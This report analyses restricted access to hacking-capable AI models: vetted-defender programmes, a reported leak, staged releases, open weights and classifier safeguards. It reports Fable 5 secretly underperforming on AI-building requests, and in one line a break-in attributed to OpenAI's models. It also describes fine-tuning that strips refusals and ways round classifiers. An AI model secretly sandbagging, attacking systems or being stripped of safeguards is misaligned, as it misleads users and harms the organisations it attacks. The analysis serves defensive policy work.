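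Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same safeguards as the public. This fits OpenAI's principle that stronger models call for stricter vetting. OpenAI criticised narrow access in April, but with a few exceptions it now relaxes the filters on its strongest model only for approved organisations. Anthropic, which began with a closed list, lets individuals apply to use its strongest hacking model with some of the filters relaxed.

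### Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, Google was withholding its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that a very limited group of testers got it first, with a focus on cyber defence. Google planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough.

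The restriction lasted 13 days, and nobody now has to prove that they are a defender to use Argon. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Ordinary users with a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription can use Argon in the Gemini app and in Google Search's AI Mode (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*).

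Thirteen days is enough to test a model's safeguards and fix a few urgent flaws, but it is very short for a programme of repairs. In the repair model used above for delays, 87% of the original flaws would still be open after 13 days at the faster rate, and 98% at the slower one. Google's release therefore looks more like a final round of testing with friendly users than a smaller version of Glasswing.

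### Defenders find flaws faster than they fix them

Glasswing's partners used the model to find at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. Across both groups, more than 33,000 flaws have so far been rated high or critical. The partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large.

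These figures include all the flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. By November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Glasswing's large members probably fixed a larger share of the flaws in their own products, since they have engineers to write the fixes and don't need to persuade volunteers to do it. Mozilla's work on Firefox supports this, but one browser is weak evidence for some 200 organisations.

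In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and it started a programme to send models and engineers to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that security experts who commented on the new tiers agreed that fixing bugs was still the bottleneck. CyberScoop covered an earlier joint report in which three security organisations warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

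After a software maker releases a fix, its customers still have to install it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from an American think tank, cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed fixes at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about stopping their machines. The briefing also cites a tracker on which the average time from a flaw's publication to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. That average covers only the flaws that matter most, those that attackers did exploit. According to Just Security, these have historically been about one in twenty.

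Giving vetted defenders a head start can make some people less safe for a while. Attackers study fixes to learn about the flaws they repair, so a burst of fixes helps organisations that install them within a day but exposes those that take months. The best-resourced members of a vetted programme usually install fixes quickly, but many of their customers do not. A developer can reduce the harm by helping customers install fixes, which may not require the restricted model. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, a product built on the public model Opus 4.8, had helped fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

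### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The one publicly reported leak of Mythos Preview began on the day of the announcement. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access through one of Anthropic's outside contractors, according to a Bloomberg report described by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but they had used it continuously for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

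Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. It said there was no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic did not confirm the group's account in these statements, but Just Security later treated the access as established.

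David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. The Discord case does not prove this, but a determined intelligence service probably has at least as many options as a group of hobbyists.

An invented example shows why the number of users matters so much. Suppose 200 organisations have 25 users each, and each user has a one in 2,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or on purpose. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak in a year is

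1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

If better security makes each person ten times less likely to leak, the probability falls to about 22%. A programme with thousands of users should therefore plan for leaks and try to notice them quickly. Anthropic's record-keeping, limits on users and short-lived access keys serve this purpose, since a company can close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

The Discord group reportedly used the model on computers that Anthropic or its vendor controlled. The reports do not mention theft of the model's weights, which would have been far worse. Defenders in Anthropic's October tiers use the model through Anthropic's own service or large cloud providers and do not receive the weights.

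### How long the lead lasted

In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview sooner than Anthropic had forecast. AlgeriaTech was already describing GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as "roughly on par" in May, but that overrated GPT-5.5, which was far behind at writing browser exploits. In September, GPT-6 Astra settled the question with a perfect score on the same exploit benchmark. OpenAI released it 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and three months after Anthropic's forecast. Google's decision to start Argon with cyber defenders suggests that it also thought its model's hacking skill deserved caution, but this is weaker evidence than a test result.

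Anthropic's closest rival therefore caught up sooner than Anthropic had forecast. The forecast may still prove right for "many" companies, since the forecast period has only just begun. OpenAI also released Astra with safeguards, so the end of Anthropic's lead did not immediately give every attacker the same skill.

Open-weight models matter more here because anyone can remove their safeguards. The IAPS briefing started from an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones in general ability, not hacking specifically, and calculated that they could reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of DeepSeek's V4-Pro with that of Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro is too old to show whether the November date was right. The institute has observed lags of five to ten months since 2025, which would put an open-weight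 equal of Mythos Preview between September 2026 and February 2027. Defenders should plan as if the lead over open-weight models is nearly over or already gone.

Restricting a model may also lengthen the lead a little. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have caught up partly through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. Limiting who can use a model gives other developers fewer chances to collect its answers.

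Whether five months was long enough depends on how fast people repaired their software. In the model of repairs above, 19% of the original flaws would still be open after 149 days at the faster rate, and 81% at the slower rate. A well-staffed browser team could plausibly manage the faster rate. Open-source projects have historically been closer to the slower rate, so most of their flaws would still have been open at the start of September.

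### Who waits

The most common objection to vetted access is that it helps those who need help least. The launch partners were mostly large technology companies with their own security teams. IAPS argues that these companies would benefit while the open-source software they all depend on fell further behind. Running Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as running Opus 4.6, so an independent researcher had little reason to spend thousands of dollars looking for flaws in a project that pays small rewards or none. A researcher who found a serious flaw could earn more by selling it to criminals or a government. IAPS also noted that the list of partners seemed to leave out the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric.

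A developer that can help only 50 organisations at first should probably choose the large companies whose code the most people run. A fix in Windows, a widely used browser or Amazon's cloud protects hundreds of millions of people, including people in countries with no Glasswing member. But these fixes don't protect software that only a few hospitals or water companies use, and they don't help organisations that can't install them.

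Both developers have moved closer to their critics' position. Anthropic admitted utilities and hospitals in June and now offers free scans to open-source projects. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, far more than the programme's 200 members. OpenAI accepts that many small hospitals, schools and water utilities could not run such a model even if they had it, and plans to reach them through security firms and government-supported programmes. That seems realistic, though it makes small organisations more dependent on their suppliers. Just Security expects many of them to move their systems to a few large, trusted companies with early access. This would improve their security but make a few companies responsible for protecting many organisations.

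Countries outside the United States have a similar complaint. European governments had very limited access at first and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The June expansion partly addressed this, but with member organisations in just over 15 countries, most of the world still has none. Anthropic says it intends to expand much further. Price is also a problem for poorer countries, where even a $20,000 search is a large expense for a small public agency without credits.

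Security vendors without access have a commercial grievance, because from April CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use a model that most of their competitors could not get. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). An AI company that also sells security tools has a conflict of interest when it decides which security firms may use its best model.

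Others suspect that the restriction is mostly advertising. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Lindner was also unsure how much of the danger was hype. The restriction brought Anthropic a lot of attention, and the free credits introduced large companies to a product they would later have to pay for. But outside tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at writing exploits, and within weeks of Altman's remark, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders. A restriction can be both good marketing and justified, so the test results are a better guide to whether it is justified than the company's motives.

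### Who should choose the defenders

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected organisation can reapply after seven days with better evidence. This is an ordinary commercial arrangement for most companies, but a stranger one for a power company whose competitors or attackers may have the model first.

The case for government-run access is that a government has duties to everyone and can pay for work that no company would find profitable. IAPS proposes that US national laboratories work with AI developers and equipment manufacturers to run a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment. It also proposes that the government fund universities to find and fix flaws in important open-source software, perhaps with access to stronger models as part of the grant. Another scheme, modelled on one in Germany, would pay the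 researchers who find flaws and the maintainers who repair them. Just Security also argues that Glasswing leaves too much to individual companies, and calls for the United States to give its allies meaningful access to defensive AI.

The American government's actions in 2026 are a warning about this idea. In the spring, the administration reportedly opposed a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for all customers. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

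The administration feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In late June the administration let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed. For about two weeks, defenders abroad had lost a tool because of a decision they had no say in. The government and Anthropic were also in a wider dispute over military use of the company's models, so security may not have been the only consideration.

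Governments have a further conflict of interest, because many hack other countries. IAPS describes how the Chinese state collects newly discovered software flaws, reports some to software makers and keeps others for attacks. Any government with its own hackers would be similarly tempted if it decided who could search which software for flaws.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually run such projects. This would reduce the conflicts of interest on both sides if the body could see the model's test results and publish its reasons for admitting or refusing applicants. It would still need developers to supply the models and governments to let foreign defenders use them. For now, Anthropic and the US government jointly decide who gets the least restricted tier, and Anthropic decides who gets the other tiers.

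## Releasing a reduced version or releasing in stages

Vetted access leaves out nearly everyone, including people who only want a strong model for programming, research or office work. A developer can offer them part of what it has built. It can publish a smaller, weaker model and hold back the largest one. It can offer the full model but withhold certain functions, such as writing exploits. Or it can let people use the model over the internet while keeping the weights to itself. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually as it learns more.

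### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early example of a staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The company had trained the model in four sizes. It published the weights of the smallest immediately and those of the other three over the next nine months.

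| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released (numbers in its weights) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, including on online forums, and tracked other groups that might soon publish a similar model. It also gave researchers at four institutions early access to the full-size version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full-size version 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full-size version's output, but considered the detector too inaccurate to rely on alone. By November,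 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full-size version.

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. They also complained that academics could not check claims about a model they did not have. OpenAI also could not stop others from building a similar model. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the largest GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released that version. They had used about $50,000 worth of computing to build it.

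Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI time to measure things that it could otherwise have measured only after the full release. But the harm it was watching for did not appear, so nobody found out whether OpenAI would have stopped the release in response.

### When only the largest model is dangerous

Releasing the smaller versions first works best when they pose a milder form of the same danger. The credibility of GPT-2's text rose gradually with size, so experience with one version was a fair guide to the next. Hacking ability can rise more steeply. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. Anthropic could have watched the public use Opus 4.6 for a year and learned little about how criminals would use a model that reliably writes browser exploits.

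Such a jump can happen when an attack has many steps. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps in a row and a single failure ends it. A smaller model that completes each step 60% of the time would succeed in 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of its attempts. A larger model that completes each step 95% of the time would succeed in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The larger model is about 1.6 times as reliable at each step but about 100 times as likely to finish the attack.

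Smaller models also don't stay harmless for long. Anthropic's Opus models rank below its Fable and Mythos models. Yet *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it launched in November 2026, gives Opus 5.5 a score of 67.6% on a benchmark of long hacking tasks with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users in September, scored 61.7%. A developer that planned to release only its second-best model to the public would have needed strong safeguards for that model too.

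In September 2026, OpenAI reversed the order it had used for GPT-2 and released its largest new model first. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. OpenAI treats both cheaper models as High for hacking, one level below Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They added to the product range, but they could not have served as a trial for Astra because they came out after it.

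### Between fully closed and fully open

Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, later argued that developers have more choices than publishing a model or keeping it secret. In 2023 she proposed a scale with six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Mythos in its first weeks of internal use |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | GPT-2 |
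| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | The ChatGPT app |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs | GPT-3 in 2020 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | BLOOM, a research model from 2022 |

A more open release lets outsiders do more to study and adapt a model, but gives the developer less control over what they do with it. The degree of openness is less helpful for judging how dangerous a release is, because two companies can offer the same kind of access with very different safeguards.

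In 2022 Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named the middle of this range "structured access." The developer controls how people interact with a model so that they can use its safe abilities but not its dangerous ones. To do this, it must limit what they can do with the model and stop them from removing those limits by altering or copying it. Offering the model as a service makes both possible, because users never hold the weights. The main releases of 2026 follow this idea closely.

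### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders in Project Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the hacking safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities.

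Nine weeks earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. In April, Anthropic had said it hoped to offer this level of ability to all its users once new safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The April condition did not specify a test for the safeguards, so Anthropic decided for itself when it had met the condition.

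The safeguards took fairly little away from the public. Anthropic reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, even though it had deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests. That average understates the burden on security staff, who routinely ask about hacking. It was also easier to widen access one function at a time. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still in place.

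One restriction on Fable 5 caused much more anger than the others. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model at first gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. After heavy criticism, Anthropic changed this so that Fable 5 either refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model, and notifies the user in both cases. The commentary considers the split between Fable and Mythos reasonable while security teams catch up, but objects to limits on work that might compete with Anthropic's. A safety restriction is easier to defend if users can see it and the developer gains nothing commercially from it.

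Anthropic has not lifted the hacking restriction for the general public. It tightened the classifiers in June, and most flagged hacking requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8. It has loosened the restriction for professionals, who have been able to apply for access to Mythos models through its verification programme since October.

Some companies can also benefit from Mythos 5 without giving it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how this works in Claude Security, a product for large customers. The customer chooses a collection of its own code for Mythos 5 to scan, then receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix. The customer has nowhere to type a request for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets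 a user steer the model towards harm.

This is probably the purest example of structured access so far, but a list of flaws is also useful to attackers. If someone got the service to scan another organisation's code, they would learn where to attack, even without an exploit. Limiting scans to a customer's own code therefore matters as much as limiting instructions.

### GPT-6 Astra's withheld functions

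OpenAI also released a single model with different limits for different users. It measured how much those limits restrict the model by comparing the share of each kind of task completed for ordinary users and for members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
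| Simulated attacks for testing defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

An ordinary user therefore got slightly less of this help from Astra than from the older model, although Astra is much better at hacking. Even with Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced tasks, such as combining several exploits into one attack or getting past a login check.

OpenAI can set these levels separately because it limits the model in two places. Filters outside the model screen its inputs and outputs, and OpenAI can relax them for a particular account. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse some requests, and it keeps refusing them when the filters are off. To remove those refusals, OpenAI trains a separate version. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the advanced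 tasks for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less, completed 95%.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to include Blue members later. It expected the safeguards to hinder legitimate users more than it ultimately wanted. OpenAI planned to allow more as its safeguards became more precise and its checks on users stronger, but it set no date or test score for this.

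OpenAI has since partly loosened the restriction. It offers GPT-6 Cyber to approved organisations, but Blue members still get no extra latitude on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why open weights remove the choice

All of these arrangements depend on the developer, or a cloud company it trusts, running the model. Fable 5's classifiers are separate systems, so anyone with the weights could run the model without them. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, publishing the weights of Fable 5, the safe version, would in practice also release Mythos 5, the dangerous one.

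Refusals learned in training offer little more protection, because further training can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200 per model. Removing refusals may have a large effect in a strong model, judging by OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6-Cyber, although OpenAI also trained that version to hack better.

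Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone and later bring it back with a stricter classifier. If people had already downloaded the weights, Anthropic could not have withdrawn the model or updated its safeguards. Limiting who may download the weights is not reliable either. Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online.

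These features are also why some defenders want open weights. A hospital or a government agency can run an open model on its own machines without showing its code to an American company. Anthropic, by contrast, introduced a rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it would keep records of all use for 30 days. An open model would also have kept working during the June suspension. These benefits are strongest for models whose hacking skill adds little to what attackers already have.

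### Testing the worst case before publishing weights

OpenAI tried to find out whether this was true of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a well-equipped attacker would. They called this malicious fine-tuning. An ordinary safety test would have shown only how the models behaved as OpenAI had trained them.

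For hacking, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on security puzzles, in an environment where it could write and run code. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold for both dangers. It was slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

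The test measures what others could turn the model into, which is what matters for open weights. Its main limitation is that attackers can keep the weights for years and apply training methods that nobody had in August 2025, so the result is an estimate of the worst case at the time of release. The test also would not have helped a developer with a model like Astra, which is Critical before anyone retrains it.

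Comparing a new model with existing open ones can also let the danger grow in small steps. Suppose each developer publishes only if its model is at most 5% more dangerous than the best open model so far. After 15 such releases, the danger could more than double (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). A fixed limit on ability prevents this, but a developer that keeps to it will gain little safety if others exceed it.

Open-weight developers in 2026 have to make this decision while the available models are improving quickly. Outside testers can help measure what those models can do, as the AI Security Institute did when it found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5 at hacking. But once a company has published the weights, such a finding can only warn defenders. An Anthropic investigation in June also indicated what attackers can get elsewhere. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find a set of flaws despite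 its safeguards, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same ones. Moonshot had published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models, so blocking this kind of request in Fable may not have denied attackers much.

### What makes a stage more than a delay

A stage is useful if the developer measures something during it and has decided which result would make it stop the release. Otherwise the stage only delays wider access. Anthropic staged subscribers' access to Fable 5 to manage demand, which was sensible but had nothing to do with hacking. It planned to include the model in their plans until 22 June, remove it the next day and restore it when it had enough computing capacity.

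A developer can't learn much about rare misuse from a small early group of users, even by measuring misuse directly, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-2. Suppose 1,000 people use a model for a month and the developer finds no attackers among them. If the true share of attackers were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when *p* is 0.3%, so the developer can't confidently rule out a share of that size. Among ten million users, 0.3% would be 30,000 attackers. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because the developer chose the first 1,000 users for being trustworthy and may have missed some misuse.

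An early stage is better suited to measuring the safeguards. The developer can pay skilled testers to attack them, count how often the safeguards block legitimate work, and measure how quickly its staff respond to alarms. It can also compare the number of serious flaws the model has found with the number software makers have fixed. The developer might then set a rule that access widens only if no tester finds a general way to obtain exploits from the model and most of the serious flaws in widely used software have fixes. If someone later finds such a way, the developer returns to the previous stage until it has blocked it.

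Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attached a rule this specific to its plans for Fable 5 or Astra. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to give US government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. This adds a stage in which someone other than the developer takes the measurements. The promise does not cover what happens if the testers think the release should be delayed.

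A developer should settle the rule for responding to bad results before a stage begins, while few people depend on the model. By the time a problem appears, customers may have built products on it, and the company will have a strong reason to play down the result.

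## Blocking dangerous requests and repairing the blocks

Before releasing Fable 5 and Astra to the public, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards that stop most hacking requests. When someone finds a way past such safeguards, the developer can often repair them without retraining the model. This repair, called a safeguard patch, changes the refusals or filters around the model but leaves its underlying hacking ability in place.

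### Refusals, classifiers, fallbacks and bans

The first safeguard is refusal training. During fine-tuning, the developer gives the model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The refusal behavior is then stored in the weights, so it needs no extra software. But the developer has to train the model again to change it, and a jailbreak can sometimes get past it.

Safety classifiers are separate from the main model, so the developer can retrain or replace them without changing that model. This makes them the natural place for a quick repair.

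The developer must also decide what a user gets when a classifier blocks a request. With Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This fallback gives a user who was blocked by mistake a useful answer, but it also gives a blocked attacker whatever help Opus 4.8 will provide. In Anthropic's hacking tests where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked requests without a fallback. With the fallback on, its results were similar to those of Opus 4.8.

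The last measure is for the developer to keep records of use, look for patterns that a single request would not reveal, and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the company used the lessons to strengthen its safeguards. Bans work poorly against people who can easily open new accounts. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, those who try to copy the company's models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

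### One request's path through Fable 5

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit for a flaw in a web server.

1. While Fable 5 processes the request, a probe reads its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it works. The probe screens all traffic for signs of hacking. It would let a request for a cake recipe through, and Fable 5 would answer as usual.
2. The probe flags the exploit request and passes the conversation to a classifier, a second language model trained for this purpose. The system combines the results from the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the request.
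3. The system blocks it and sends it to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own and may refuse.
4. Anthropic normally keeps a record of the exchange for 30 days, so that it can later connect it with other suspicious requests.

Anthropic describes the probe and classifier in its system card for Fable 5.1, and SC Media reported the same two stages for the original Fable 5. The probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations that the model already computes. The classifier takes more compute, but it runs only on the small share of traffic that the probe passes on.

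To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long jobs that the model carries out alone, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

The notice to the user also helps attackers by showing them which attempts failed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust.

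### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, so the developer has to decide which requests are too dangerous to allow. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
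| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests usually score above 70. If the developer blocks only requests above 70, it misses a harmful request that scores 60. Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch that request but also block every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70.

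The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. Suppose the limit is 50 and a jailbreak lowers every request's score by 15 points. A harmless request that scored 60 drops to 45 and gets through, but a harmful one that scored 80 drops only to 65 and stays blocked. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class.

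Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Before the launch, an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flagged requests that are harmful is

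99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

If each request came from a different person, a developer that banned everyone it flagged would remove about 100 honest users for each attacker. Catching the last 1% of harmful requests would barely change this ratio. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the harmful share of flagged requests to about 9%.

A second check helps more. Suppose another classifier has the same error rates, makes mistakes independently of the first, and checks only the 10,098 flagged requests. It would flag about 98 of the harmful requests and 100 of the harmless ones, so about half of the requests still flagged would be harmful. However, the system would now miss two harmful requests instead of one. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because both classifiers are likely to misjudge the same requests.

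The result also depends on what share of requests are harmful. Among people who ask for exploits, attackers are presumably much more common than 1 in 10,000. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, half of the first classifier's alarms would be real.

Longer sessions are more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per request and errors are independent, a session of 20 harmless requests has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. To interrupt only 5% of such sessions, a developer would need a rate of about 0.26% per request.

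### Published false-alarm figures

Anthropic reported that safeguards intervened in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes justified interventions as well as false alarms, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model in addition to hacking. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

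An anonymous June test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from an academic benchmark. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, and the tester's software got an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The blocked questions included all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 15 on computer security. Textbook questions are probably much less likely than practical tasks to trigger a hacking classifier, which may explain why the computer-security result seems to conflict with the Vals AI result.

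Security professionals had more trouble with the safeguards. One practitioner told SecurityBrief UK that legitimate security requests triggered them significantly more than 5% of the time. Terms central to routine defensive work, such as the catalogue numbers of known flaws, often set them off. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

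Anthropic has since made the safeguards less intrusive. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic estimated that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer hacking-related interruptions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards. Some of this reduction comes from a rule change that lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. The safeguards still block exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code attackers often lack.

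In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defended the strict safeguards. He argued that without Fable, the public would have had Opus 4.8 for everything, not an unrestricted Mythos, so users were better off with Fable even with 5% of sessions interrupted. This argument is convincing for most users, but less so for defenders who work mainly on security, since they may get Opus 4.8 most of the time.

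### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

Hugging Face ran into a serious false alarm in July while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

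The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours. The attacker's data and the passwords in the logs never left the company's systems.

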